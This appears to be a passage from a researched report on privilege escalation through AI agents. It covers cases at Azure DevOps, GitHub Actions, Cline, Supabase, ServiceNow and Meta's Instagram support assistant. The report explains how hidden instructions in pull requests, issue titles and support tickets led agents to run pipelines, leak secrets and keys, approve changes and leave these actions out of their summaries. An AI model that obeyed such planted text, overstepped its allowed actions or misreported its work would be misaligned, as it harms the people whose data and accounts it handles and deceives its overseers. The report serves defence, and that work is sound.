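*Invisible Ink* (2026), a post by the security company Secure.com, describes a test against Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps, which companies use to store code, run releases and keep internal documentation. Manifold's Francisco Rosales put instructions in a pull request's description, inside an HTML comment, which browsers don't display. The web interface showed only a tidy description of a small change, but the interface that programs use returned the full text, including the comment, and the server passed it to the agent.

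The attacker in this test could work in one project but had no access to another, which handled payments. The reviewer had access to both. When the reviewer asked an agent to review the attacker's pull request, the agent started a release pipeline in the payments project and opened a confidential page in that project's internal wiki. It then posted the page as a comment on the pull request. The hidden text also included instructions to approve the pull request and leave these actions out of the agent's summary. The attack worked on GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code.

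Reading the wiki page is horizontal escalation, much like the GitHub case, because the attacker used a colleague's access to see another project's documents. But the reviewer is usually more senior than the attacker, and companies tend to restrict who may start a production release or approve a change. Getting the agent to do these things is also vertical escalation, because it gave the attacker the functions of a higher rank.

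Microsoft had already built a defence called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text to help the model tell data from instructions. The server applied it to wiki pages and pipeline output but not to pull request descriptions. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports that the researchers think spotlighting makes injection harder but doesn't eliminate it. Extending it to descriptions would close this gap, but a better-written comment might still work.

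Microsoft acknowledged and triaged the report. When Secure.com published its post on 22 July, Microsoft had not released a fix, and the flaw had no number in the public vulnerability catalogue.

Secure.com recommends giving the agent a token for only the project under review. Such a token would have protected the wiki page and the payments pipeline, just as a token for one repository would have protected the GitHub user's private files. It would not have stopped the agent from approving the attacker's pull request, because the request was in that project. To prevent this, the company would also have to remove the agent's approval function or require a person to approve each change.

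### Agents that run with the project's own keys

In both attacks, a developer started the session and the agent used that developer's rights. Many software projects also run agents in pipelines that start automatically.

GitHub's pipeline service, GitHub Actions, runs a workflow whenever a chosen event occurs, such as someone opening an issue. A workflow is a list of steps written by the project's maintainers (the people in charge of its code), and it runs on a temporary machine. It receives a token for the repository, and maintainers can give it other keys, such as one for publishing new releases. These keys are service credentials, which in other applications can bypass a database's rules about who may see which record.

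Maintainers have begun using agents to sort incoming issues, suggest labels and draft replies. A stranger who files an issue can therefore start the agent and write the text it reads.

In Invariant Labs' attack, the escalation was horizontal. The attacker gained the private files of one developer, and both were ordinary GitHub users in charge of their own repositories. A pipeline agent has no user whose rights could limit it. It works with the project's keys, which only the maintainers are supposed to control. An outsider who steers the agent can therefore act as a maintainer, which is vertical escalation.

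Taken literally, the least-trusted-author rule would limit an agent that reads a stranger's issue to reading public code and posting comments. It couldn't label the issue, since GitHub reserves labels for people with a role in the project. A maintainer might reasonably make an exception for labels because a wrong label does little harm, but an exception for release keys is much harder to justify.

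The security company Aikido found that many projects had workflows that put the text of an issue, a pull request or a code change into an agent's prompt while the agent had access to powerful keys (Daelman, *PromptPwnd*). Underhill covered the research on 4 December 2025 in *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions*.

One of the affected projects was Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent. Google used Gemini to sort the project's issues. The workflow passed each issue's title and body through environment variables, a common way to keep the machine from running the text as a command. This did not prevent prompt injection, because the model still read the text.

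Google had limited the agent to a few fairly harmless-looking commands, which let it print text and view, edit or comment on an issue. But the agent could also read its Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. Aikido filed a bug report with hidden instructions, and the agent replaced the body of the issue with its Gemini key and GitHub token. Aikido ran the test on a private copy with test credentials, but on a public repository anyone could have read the key and token. Google fixed the workflow within four days of being told of the flaw.

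Daelman says that the pattern affected at least five unnamed Fortune 500 companies and that only some of the workflows had a confirmed attack route. Aikido sells software that scans for such flaws, so it benefits from a high estimate. The Gemini CLI case is firmer evidence, because Aikido describes the attack in detail and Google fixed the flaw.

By default, the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex made for GitHub Actions run only when triggered by someone with write access to the repository, who can already do much of what the agent can do. This safeguard also makes the agents ignore issues filed by strangers, so they are of little use for sorting those issues. Some projects therefore turn it off with a setting that lets anyone trigger the agent.

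Daelman calls this setting extremely dangerous for Claude Code. In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could trigger such a workflow could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token, even if Claude fetched the issue text itself instead of receiving it in the prompt. For the attack to work on Codex, the project would also have to weaken a second setting.

Even when the check is on, it covers only the person who starts the agent. If a maintainer asks an agent to look into a stranger's issue, the maintainer passes the check, and the stranger's text still enters the agent's context. The least-trusted-author rule takes both the maintainer and the stranger into account.

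According to CyberScoop, Daelman presented the research as the first evidence that such attacks can affect real software projects on platforms like GitHub. The research was a demonstration, but in February 2026 somebody used a stolen key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding agent whose issue-sorting workflow had the same weakness.

### From an issue title to Cline's release keys

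Cline is an open-source agent that developers add to their code editors or run from the command line. On 21 December 2025, less than three weeks after the coverage of Aikido's research, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read and answered new issues. They turned off the check on who could trigger the workflow and let Claude run any command on the pipeline's machine.

The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed this within days. He later explained in *Clinejection* how an outsider could use an issue's title to reach the keys Cline used to publish its software.

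| Step | What made it possible | Agent or conventional flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An outsider files an issue with instructions in its title | Any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, which put the title into Claude's prompt | Agent |
| Claude installs the outsider's software on the pipeline's machine | Claude could run any command, and installing a package can run code inside it | Agent |
| The outsider's code replaces files in the project's cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time | Workflows on the project's main branch share one cache | Conventional |
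| The nightly release loads the replaced files, and the outsider's code copies the publishing keys | A workflow that held publishing keys trusted the shared cache | Conventional |
| The outsider publishes a new version of Cline | The keys for nightly test versions could also publish ordinary ones | Conventional |

Claude's part ended when it installed the outsider's package. The package then ran as an ordinary program, and Claude had no opportunity to inspect what it did.

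The issue-sorting workflow would have looked fairly safe to someone who reviewed it in isolation. Cline had restricted the workflow's GitHub token, and the only key directly exposed was the Claude API key. The publishing keys were in a different workflow, but the two workflows shared a cache. GitHub doesn't let a workflow overwrite a cached file, but it deletes old ones when the cache grows too large. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then put altered files in their place. This had become much easier in November 2025, when GitHub started deleting the excess immediately instead of once a day.

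The last step depended on what each release key covered. The Visual Studio Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two of the three places where Cline published its software, tie a key to the publisher rather than to one product. The third, npm, ties it to a package, but Cline used the same package for its nightly and ordinary versions. Separate keys for the nightly version therefore offered little protection.

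Khan tested Claude's part of the attack on a copy of the repository, using Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline used. Claude ran the outsider's code in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. He had already used the cache technique successfully in other research. His account shows that the agent let an outsider do with a bug report's title what had previously required contributing code, compromising a maintainer or finding a conventional weakness in the pipeline.

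### The unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried again on 8 January, wrote to the chief executive on 18 January and sent a last email on 7 February. None of this led to a fix, so he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow the same day, stopped using the cache in workflows with publishing keys, and began replacing the keys.

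Someone else may have already exploited the flaw. Khan found odd failures in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February that matched the traces left by his own publicly available cache-poisoning tool. On 10 February, an anonymous emailer claimed to him to have working keys for npm and OpenVSX. He passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing keys. It also said it had checked every release since 21 December, including 41 versions on npm, and found nothing unauthorised.

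But Cline had deleted the wrong npm key, and the exposed one still worked. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Cline's *Post-mortem* says the only change was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's machine. The release did not affect Cline's extensions for code editors. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the project's security advisory, gives the same time and attributes the release to a compromised npm key.

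Security company StepSecurity's monitoring system detected the release 14 minutes later. Cline took about eight hours to publish a clean version, mark the unauthorised one as deprecated and revoke the right key. By then, version 2.3.0 had about 4,000 downloads, according to StepSecurity's Likhith (2026). The number of victims may be smaller, since automated systems may fetch the same package repeatedly.

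The harm was small because of what the attacker chose to install. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), considered the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service. The attacker could have used the same key to deliver software that stole passwords. An attacker who published with the editor extension's keys could have reached many more users. Cline had recently celebrated five million installs, and many editors install updates automatically.

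Investigators haven't publicly established how the attacker obtained the npm key. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says the exact method is unconfirmed, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the issue-sorting workflow. Khan calls the workflow the most obvious route but isn't certain the attacker used it. A commentary, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, says more confidently that the attacker found Khan's public test before Khan announced the flaw and used it against Cline.

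The evidence fits that version well. The nightly releases failed while the workflow was open to everyone, the failures looked like the work of Khan's tool, and the attacker obtained one of the keys that Khan's attack route would expose. But the traces come from the cache attack, so they don't prove that the attacker entered through Claude. The Cline case is firm evidence that somebody stole and used a release key, but weaker evidence that the theft began with prompt injection.

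Several conventional measures would have stopped the release even if Claude had followed the instructions in the bug report's title. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* points out that Cline had already set up trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release from the project's own pipeline without a stored key. But npm still accepted a long-lived key, which bypassed that process. If Cline had disabled publishing with such keys, as Plate recommends, the stolen key would have been useless on npm.

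Khan recommends limiting the agent to reading files and making the few GitHub calls that sorting issues requires. An outsider could then still have got Claude to post a foolish reply, but not to run a program. He also recommends keeping the cache away from release workflows and publishing nightly versions under a separate identity. Any one of these changes would have blocked the attack he described. More general defences control where untrusted text may flow and which functions it may influence.

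Outsiders have continued to test pipeline agents. In June 2026 Microsoft (2026) described someone filing issues with instructions hidden in HTML comments, which Manifold also used in Azure DevOps a month later. The person targeted a copy of a large open-source documentation project, whose agent could search the repository, read its files and open pull requests. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to find out which instructions worked before reporting or exploiting them elsewhere.

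## Support tickets read by an agent with higher privileges

A support desk lets people ask somebody with more authority to do what they can't do themselves. A customer can't see why a payment failed, and an employee can't give herself access to a shared folder, so each writes a ticket for a person with wider rights to read. If that person has an agent with the same rights read it instead, the ticket's author can put text into the agent's context. The author can usually see updates to the ticket, so instructions in it could lead the agent to post private data where the author can read it.

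In 2025 researchers demonstrated such attacks on two products, the database service Supabase and the workplace software ServiceNow. The Supabase agent used a credential that bypasses the database's rules about who may see what. The attack on ServiceNow worked even though the agent had exactly the rights it was supposed to have.

### Row-level security

Supabase hosts databases for people who build web applications. An application usually keeps all its customers' messages in one table, with one message to a row, so permission to read the table would let every customer read everybody's messages. Row-level security prevents this with a rule that the database applies to each row. For a table of support messages, the rule might be that customers see only the rows that carry their own customer number. If customer *c* then asks for everything in table T, the database answers as if the table contained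 only

{ *r* ∈ T : owner(*r*) = *c* }

Such a rule checks the object as well as the function, so it would have stopped the invoice thief, as long as the shop's server queried the database under that customer's identity.

The rules that apply to a query depend on the role used to run it. *When AI Has Root*, a post by Pomerium, which sells access controls for agents, lists three roles in the Supabase case. Customers had a public role that let them create only their own tickets and messages. Support staff could read and answer tickets but couldn't open sensitive tables. The third role, service_role, bypasses the row rules and can run any command on any table. Supabase warns developers never to expose this role's key to customers.

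### How private rows reached a customer's ticket

The company General Analysis published the attack in mid-2025. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's scenario. A developer works in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and has connected the agent to the application's database through Supabase's MCP server. The connection uses service_role. An attacker files a support ticket containing instructions for the agent, and the developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets.

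The agent looks up how the database is organised and fetches the messages in the newest ticket, which brings the attacker's text into its context. It then runs one command that reads every row of a private table of secret access tokens, and another that adds the tokens to the attacker's ticket as a new message. The attacker reloads the page and can read the tokens, because the row rules let customers read the messages in their own tickets.

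The damage depends on the role that the agent uses:

| Role the agent uses | Can it read the table of tokens? | Can it write in tickets? | What the planted text can achieve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The customer's | No | Only in the customer's own | Nothing that the customer couldn't do alone |
| A support employee's | No | Yes | It can copy another customer's messages into the attacker's ticket |
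| A read-only user's | Yes | No | It can bring the tokens into the context but can't put them in the ticket |
| service_role | Yes | Yes | It can copy the tokens into the attacker's ticket |

When the agent uses service_role, the escalation is vertical, because a customer obtains secrets reserved for the application's developers. If the agent had used the support role instead, the database would have blocked access to the table of tokens. But support staff need to read and reply to every customer's messages, so the planted text could still have made the agent put one customer's messages into another's ticket. This would be horizontal escalation, using only the permissions that ordinary support work requires.

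Pomerium blames the exemption from row-level security, which explains why the database allowed the access. But giving the agent the developer's personal credentials might not have helped, because the developer built the application and was probably allowed to read the table of tokens. The agent needed a role suited to reading tickets, with much narrower permissions than the developer's or the application's.

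### Supabase's response

Supabase had begun adding safeguards before the attack became widely known. In July 2025 one of its engineers described them on the forum Hacker News. A few weeks earlier, the company had started to recommend read-only access in its documentation. It had also changed the server to wrap every query result in a warning that discourages the model from following instructions in the data, and had written automated tests to check that the attack failed on weaker models. After these changes the published attacks stopped working, even on Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model. The engineer nevertheless called prompt injection "generally an unsolved problem". He also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or replied to its messages.

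Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) acknowledges that the warnings, and experiments with a second model that looks for dangerous content, reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. According to the post, nobody had reported a leak of a customer's data through MCP. The post also denies that MCP bypasses row-level security, because the database still enforces its rules, but acknowledges that the server can run with higher privileges, as it did in this case. These statements are compatible because the database enforces its rules only on roles that are subject to them, and the agent used a role that wasn't.

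Read-only mode is the most concrete safeguard. When a developer turns it on, Supabase runs the agent's queries as a database user that cannot write, and disables other tools that change anything, such as those for creating projects or deploying code. With it on, the agent in the General Analysis scenario could still have read the tokens but couldn't have added them to the ticket. Enforcing the limit through the database user is sensible. Datadog Security Labs found that Anthropic's example of a read-only MCP server for the same kind of database could be made to run arbitrary commands.

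Read-only mode doesn't limit whose data the agent reads. Once the tokens are in the agent's context, they can leak through any other outbound channel. If the developer has also connected GitHub's server, for instance, the agent could publish the tokens in a pull request. An editor that displays images from the web could leak them in an image URL, as Copilot did. Willison credits read-only mode with removing the attacker's way of getting the data out, but he still sees enormous risk in it and wanted Supabase to warn developers more explicitly.

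Read-only mode is also optional. The server's plain address gives the agent write access. Supabase recommends the read-only setting and includes it in the address that developers copy from its dashboard or documentation, but many will need to turn it off because they connect an agent partly so that it can build and change tables.

Two other settings would not have protected the tokens. Developers can restrict the server to one project, but the tickets and tokens were in the same database. They can also switch off groups of tools, but the tool that reads tickets runs any query it receives, including one for the tokens.

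Supabase mainly recommends never connecting an agent to a production database, the one real customers use. This would work, since a test database has no real secrets and strangers can't file tickets there. But the September post also explains why many people won't follow the advice. Its author at first wanted to object to General Analysis's test setup, then recognised that "vibe coders", who build software mostly by instructing an AI, develop directly on production databases. They often work alone, with no security team to stop them.

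Finer permissions would suit these users better, because they could keep a single database and give the agent access to less of it. The engineer said in July 2025 that Supabase was working on tokens that specify which services an agent may use and whether it may write data, and the September post also listed these tokens as planned. In its current documentation, Supabase still tells developers who set up the connection manually to grant write access to every available scope, because the server doesn't yet support anything narrower. The same documentation now uses the malicious support ticket as its example of prompt injection and describes the warnings around query results as "not foolproof".

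### A ticket that recruited a second agent

Companies use ServiceNow to handle their employees' problems and requests, such as a broken laptop or a forgotten password. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published an attack on Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product. (ServiceNow (2026) has since combined Now Assist with other products under the name Otto.)

Aaron Costello, who led AppOmni's research, calls the attack second-order prompt injection, and Supabase calls the ticket attack on its server "stored prompt injection". Both terms mean cross-user prompt injection.

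Costello deployed two agents that come with the product, in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One reads and summarises incident tickets so that staff can categorise them. The other manages records, and can read, create and update tickets and other kinds of task. He then created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.

This user filed a ticket and wrote in its description that the agent had to copy another ticket's contents into this one to finish its original task. The user also suggested finding another agent if the first couldn't do it. When the administrator set the first agent to work on the ticket, the record-management agent was brought in, and the closed ticket's contents were copied into the user's ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on the whole time.

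One employee had read another's ticket, which is horizontal escalation. In other tests, Costello used more complex instructions to get an agent to assign the administrator role to the attacker. This vertical escalation is worse because it outlasts the agent's session, so the attacker can log in and open any ticket without tricking an agent again. Where the system could send email, Costello could also get the contents of records emailed out of it. He doesn't give a success rate for any of these tests, so it's unclear how reliably the attacks work.

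### How the agents found each other

Nobody had put the two agents in the same workflow. A Now Assist component called the Orchestrator looks for a suitable agent when a task needs one. *ServiceNow's Exploring Now Assist AI agents* presents this as a way to help agents that run into difficulties. The attacker used this feature by suggesting a search for another agent.

Three conditions had to hold before one agent could recruit another, and all three held by default. The language model had to support discovery, and both models that customers could choose did. The agents also had to belong to the same team, and ServiceNow automatically put agents in one team if a company deployed them to the same chat assistant. According to AppOmni, users often didn't realise this. The second agent also had to be marked as discoverable, which happened automatically when someone published it.

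An administrator could easily have misunderstood the last setting. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer*, a help page from May 2025, says that a discoverable agent runs when it matches a "user's utterance". This makes the setting sound like a choice about which agents people can call up by asking. But in Costello's test, the text that brought in the second agent came from a ticket whose author wasn't allowed to use either agent.

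Discovery also makes it harder to judge whether an agent has too many functions. The summarising agent would have looked harmless in a review, because it could only read tickets. Let F(*i*) be the set of functions that agent *i* has. If agents 1 to *n* are discoverable members of one team, text that reaches any of them can potentially lead to a call to any function in

F(1) ∪ F(2) ∪ … ∪ F(*n*)

Each agent a company adds to the team can therefore make a ticket more dangerous, even if only the summarising agent reads it. AppOmni recommends splitting agents into small teams, each with only the agents its task needs. If the record-management agent had been in a different team, the summarising agent couldn't have recruited it. Small teams don't help when a task needs an agent that can both read and update tickets, because the attacker then doesn't need a second agent.

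### ServiceNow's reply and AppOmni's interest

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risks of these settings more clearly. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that the company would make no other changes. ServiceNow did patch BodySnatcher, a separate vulnerability that AppOmni found in the same product.

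AppOmni doesn't dispute that the software worked as designed. Costello told The Hacker News that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". The two companies disagree about who should have to act. ServiceNow leaves it to customers to separate and restrict their agents, and all the necessary settings exist. But customers can't separate teams they don't know about, and Costello found that many administrators were unaware of the components that let agents discover each other. A safer default would protect those customers too, though it would be somewhat less convenient for companies that want their agents to cooperate.

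AppOmni has a commercial interest because it sells AgentGuard, a product that monitors ServiceNow agents for suspicious behaviour, and Costello's post promotes it several times. The mechanism is credible, since ServiceNow confirmed it. Costello's claim that organisations which don't closely examine their settings are "likely already at risk" needs more caution, because the attack works only if the agents' tools run without a person's approval. AppOmni's first recommendation is to require that approval for powerful tools, which customers can do without buying anything. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted by MIT, lists the finding as research into a risk rather than as an incident.

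### Why checking the user did not help

The usual remedy for an agent with a service credential is session binding, which runs every tool call with the logged-in user's credentials. If a customer's agent can do only what the customer can do, the customer gains nothing by manipulating it. Now Assist already worked this way. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, explained in September 2025 that an agent by default inherits the permissions of whoever invokes it.

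In Costello's test, an administrator started the agent, so it correctly ran with the administrator's rights. Those rights included reading the closed ticket, updating the attacker's ticket and assigning roles, and the attacker used them by writing a ticket. Checking the user's rights again before every call would not have stopped the attack, because ServiceNow would have checked the rights of the administrator who started the agent, not those of the attacker who wrote the text.

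Session binding would have protected the closed ticket if another low-ranking employee's agent had read the attacker's text, because that agent couldn't have opened the closed ticket either. The protection therefore weakens as the reader's rank rises. This helps an attacker who writes to a support desk, because someone with wide permissions will probably read the attacker's ticket eventually.

ServiceNow has a control that can reduce an agent's rights below those of its user. ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents*, updated in September 2026, describes it as an intersection. If R(*u*) is the set of roles that user *u* holds and L is a list of roles that an administrator has approved for the agent, the agent runs with

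R(*u*) ∩ L

With role masking, an administrator's agent can work without the administrator role. The setting is on by default, according to ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents*, and the company warns that without it, agents inherit every role of the user who invokes them. Agents that run with their user's roles must have a list of approved roles, according to ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent*, but an administrator with sufficient rights can tick a box that allows all roles.

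The formula resembles the least-trusted-author rule, but L is a fixed list that doesn't depend on who wrote the ticket. If L leaves out the roles needed to change other people's permissions, the agent can't make the attacker an administrator, as it does in one of Costello's attacks. But the record-management agent needs to read and update tickets, so any useful list would have to include roles for both. If those roles cover all tickets, the agent could still copy the contents of one into another, as Costello also had it do. Role masking would then stop the vertical escalation but not the horizontal one, just as a support employee's database role would have done in the Supabase case.

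A company could close this gap by limiting the agent to the ticket the user asked about, much as Invariant Labs would limit a coding agent to one repository per session. The agent could then neither open the closed ticket nor alter the attacker's account. But it also couldn't search old tickets to see how colleagues solved the same problem, which is one of the more useful things an agent can do at a support desk.

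The least-trusted-author rule would have stopped both attacks too, because the ticket's author could neither read the closed ticket nor assign roles. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of the Supabase attack favoured much the same rule but thought it would be "hell to get it right".

In a support ticket, an employee's ordinary request for access to the sales folder has much the same form as an attacker's instruction to grant them administrator rights, since each asks for something its author can't do alone. The rule blocks both, so a person has to decide whether to give the employee access.

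## Support assistants with powers their callers lack

The author of a malicious support ticket has to wait for someone with wider rights to run an agent on it. But some companies give a support assistant wide rights of its own and let the public talk to it, so a caller can immediately ask it for something that belongs to another person. The danger here comes from excessive agency rather than cross-user prompt injection, because callers write only in their own sessions.

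In April and May 2026, thieves took over Instagram accounts by using a support assistant that had powers they lacked. ServiceNow had fixed a related flaw, BodySnatcher, in October 2025. That flaw would have let an outsider pose as a company's administrator and get an agent to create a second administrator.

### Recovering an account without a login

When Instagram users forget their passwords, the site can send a reset link to the email address on file. Only someone who can read that mailbox can use the link, so access to the mailbox serves as proof of owning the account. Users who have also lost access to the mailbox need help from support, which was hard to get. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a security blog's estimate that recovering a valuable account could take weeks.

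Instagram's owner, Meta, announced an AI support assistant in December 2025 and rolled it out widely in March 2026. On its product page, Meta promises to resolve account problems "from start to finish" and says the assistant can reset passwords and change contact information. Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people who weren't logged in, starting with some cases in the United States and Canada.

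Session binding can't help with these callers, because someone who can't log in has no session. The server has no token identifying the caller, and the code around the model has no user credentials for running tool calls, so a recovery assistant must use the company's own authority, which extends to every account. Something other than a login has to establish which account the caller owns.

### How the thieves took over accounts

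On 1 June, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that videos of the method were circulating on Telegram. In the video that Krebs on Security describes, the attacker used a VPN to make the connection appear to come from near the target's home, then started a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and with the code the attacker could set a new password.

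Several checks stood between the attacker and the account, but most of them didn't test ownership:

| Check | What passing it showed | How attackers dealt with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location | The connection seemed to come from near the owner's home | They used a VPN |
| One-time code | The caller could read the new mailbox | They gave an address of their own |
| Selfie, in some cases | The camera saw something that looked like the owner | They reportedly faked it with AI |
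| Two-factor authentication at login | The person logging in had the owner's phone or another second proof | They said that they couldn't get past it |

The code went to the attacker's mailbox, so it proved only that the attacker could read their own mail. In the Comet attack, by contrast, Perplexity sent its login code to the right mailbox, where an agent read it. According to Security Affairs' *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support*, the news site TechCrunch verified that the mailbox in the video had received the code, which is good evidence that the demonstration was genuine.

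Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) reports that attackers apparently used fake videos made from the target's own Instagram pictures to pass the selfie check, which was meant to test identity.

Many of the thieves wanted short or memorable usernames, which collectors buy on underground markets. The group that released the video claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars. Press reports linked the method to takeovers of accounts belonging to the Obama White House, the beauty retailer Sephora and a senior US Space Force official. Meta confirmed that the dormant White House account had been hacked but disputed that the hacker had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

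### The figures in Meta's filing

American states require companies to report certain data breaches, and Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 affected people, 30 of them in Maine. Meta reported that the breach began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. The entry doesn't specify whether the total includes people outside the United States.

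The total may be too high. According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted people whose passwords somebody had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. Some of those resets may have been legitimate requests from the accounts' owners. Meta calls its figure of 37 users in Nebraska an upper bound for the same reason.

The total could also be too low. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), 404 Media found that people on Telegram had been discussing the vulnerability since March, some weeks before the start date Meta gave. The discussions don't prove that anyone had succeeded by then, but any takeovers in March would fall outside the reported period.

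Either way, the thefts continued for about six weeks before Meta discovered them. This may be partly because a fraudulent reset looked much like a legitimate one. The assistant's job was to change login details for people who couldn't log in, and it used the same functions whether the person was a thief or the account's owner.

### A software bug or a gullible assistant

Meta blames ordinary software for the failure. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but a bug "in a separate code path" meant that the system didn't properly verify the caller's email address. SecurityWeek quotes the same explanation from the Maine filing. The system should have rejected the request if the caller's address differed from the one on the account. Instead it sent a password reset link to the caller's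 address.

Others have described the attack as a kind of persuasion. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots, much like human support staff, are eager to help and vulnerable to trickery. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, quotes Meta's explanation but also says hackers repeatedly tricked the chatbot simply by asking it.

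The known requests support Meta's version better. In the video that 404 Media describes, the attacker supplied a username and a new address and offered to pass on the code. The attacker didn't invent an emergency or hide any text, and nobody has shown that the assistant had to be persuaded. Willison (2026) thinks the case hardly qualifies as prompt injection, and advises other companies not to set up support bots in a way that would "allow one-shot account takeovers".

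Still, Meta has a reason to prefer this explanation, because a bug in one code path sounds easier to fix than an assistant that acts on whatever callers tell it. Meta's letter also describes a reset link that went to the wrong address, while the videos show the assistant linking a new address and sending a code. Both may describe the same procedure, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the assistant's instructions and the code around it.

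The disagreement matters less for the remedy than it might seem to. Let E(*x*) be the set of email addresses on file for account *x*. Before the system sends a reset for *x* to an address *e*, ordinary code should check that

*e* ∈ E(*x*)

If Meta is right, its code failed to make this comparison correctly. If the assistant was persuaded, Meta had left the decision to a model and no code enforced it. Code that made the comparison correctly would have stopped the takeovers in either case, because its result doesn't depend on how the caller words the request.

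A more suspicious model would have been a poor substitute, because it couldn't have reliably identified owners from the chat alone. Usernames are public, anyone can claim to have lost access, and an honest owner in a hurry might write exactly what the thief wrote. The model could have protected accounts by refusing everyone, but that would have meant refusing the owners too.

The comparison also turns away owners who have lost the mailbox on file, and they are the people who most need a support desk. To help them, a company has to accept other evidence of identity, and the reported selfie fakes show how hard it is to find good evidence. Code can still block any address change until the caller has passed the identity check. It could also send a warning to the old address and wait a few days before making the change, to give the real owner time to object.

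Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) argues that a person used to perform the missing check. A support worker who saw a stranger trying to reroute a celebrity's recovery email would have sensed that something was wrong and refused. More broadly, the essay argues that many organisations never wrote some of their permission checks into software because they relied on the discretion of whoever handled the request. Replacing that person with an agent removes the check, and no later step detects that it is missing.

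Goldin's comparison is a useful warning for any company that automates a support desk, but it gives human support workers somewhat too much credit. Thieves have long deceived them too, and The Next Web notes that thieves also used to bribe phone company employees to hand over a target's number. If Meta's letter is accurate, Meta intended software to check the address, so the case is partly an ordinary programming failure.

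### What Meta changed

Meta says it disabled the tool on 31 May, the day it discovered the problem, and cancelled every reset link the faulty path had produced. It also made affected users authenticate again before accessing their accounts. Before relaunching the tool, it plans to fix the comparison of email addresses at the start of account recovery, and it is reviewing similar procedures on its other platforms. All these measures concern the software around the model, and the letter mentions no change to the model itself.

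The Next Web reports that more users lost access on 2 June, a day after Meta declared the problem fixed, and that people in the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. These reports are hard to reconcile with Meta having already switched off the tool. Some owners may have been slow to notice an earlier theft, and people who sell stolen accounts have a reason to advertise a working method.

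Malwarebytes passes on a report of another attack, which used a modified Instagram app to send the assistant hidden characters. If that report is right, attackers had begun to manipulate the model itself. A correct comparison in code would still stop a reset from going to a new address, whatever the model did.

### What two-factor authentication prevented

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code from the user's phone. According to Meta, someone who had reset a password through the tool could log in only if the account's owner hadn't turned this on. The hackers who released the video also said their method failed against protected accounts. Krebs on Security concludes that even codes sent by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have blocked the attack.

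Early reports were less clear about two-factor authentication. MacRumors (2026) wrote on 1 June that Meta's support appeared to have bypassed it in some cases, and CPO Magazine reports that some victims said the same. Engadget corrected its story on 10 June to say that attackers had triggered password resets on protected accounts but hadn't taken them over.

That correction probably explains much of the confusion. An owner who received an unexpected reset notice, or found that the old password no longer worked, could easily have concluded that two-factor authentication had failed too. But Meta's total of 20,225 can't show whether thieves got into any accounts protected by two-factor authentication, because Meta counted only people without it.

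The second factor worked because ordinary code required it at login, after the assistant had finished, regardless of what the caller had told the assistant. This protection would disappear if a support assistant could also turn off two-factor authentication for callers who say they have lost their phones. Companies will be tempted to add that function because people lose their phones.

### A vertical function with a horizontal result

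Instagram users can change the email address on their own accounts after logging in. Attaching a new address for someone who can't log in is a separate function that normally belongs to support staff. The thieves didn't have this function themselves but used it through the assistant, so in this respect the escalation was vertical.

These account takeovers were horizontal privilege escalation. A thief who took over an account could read its messages and post under its name, as its owner could, but gained no standing power over Instagram itself. To take a second account, the thief had to ask the assistant again.

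The two descriptions suggest different repairs. Removing the assistant's recovery function would stop the vertical part but also end the service. Checking that the caller owns the account stops the horizontal part and keeps the service. In (function, object) notation, the assistant may offer a caller (attach address, caller's account) but never (attach address, another person's account).

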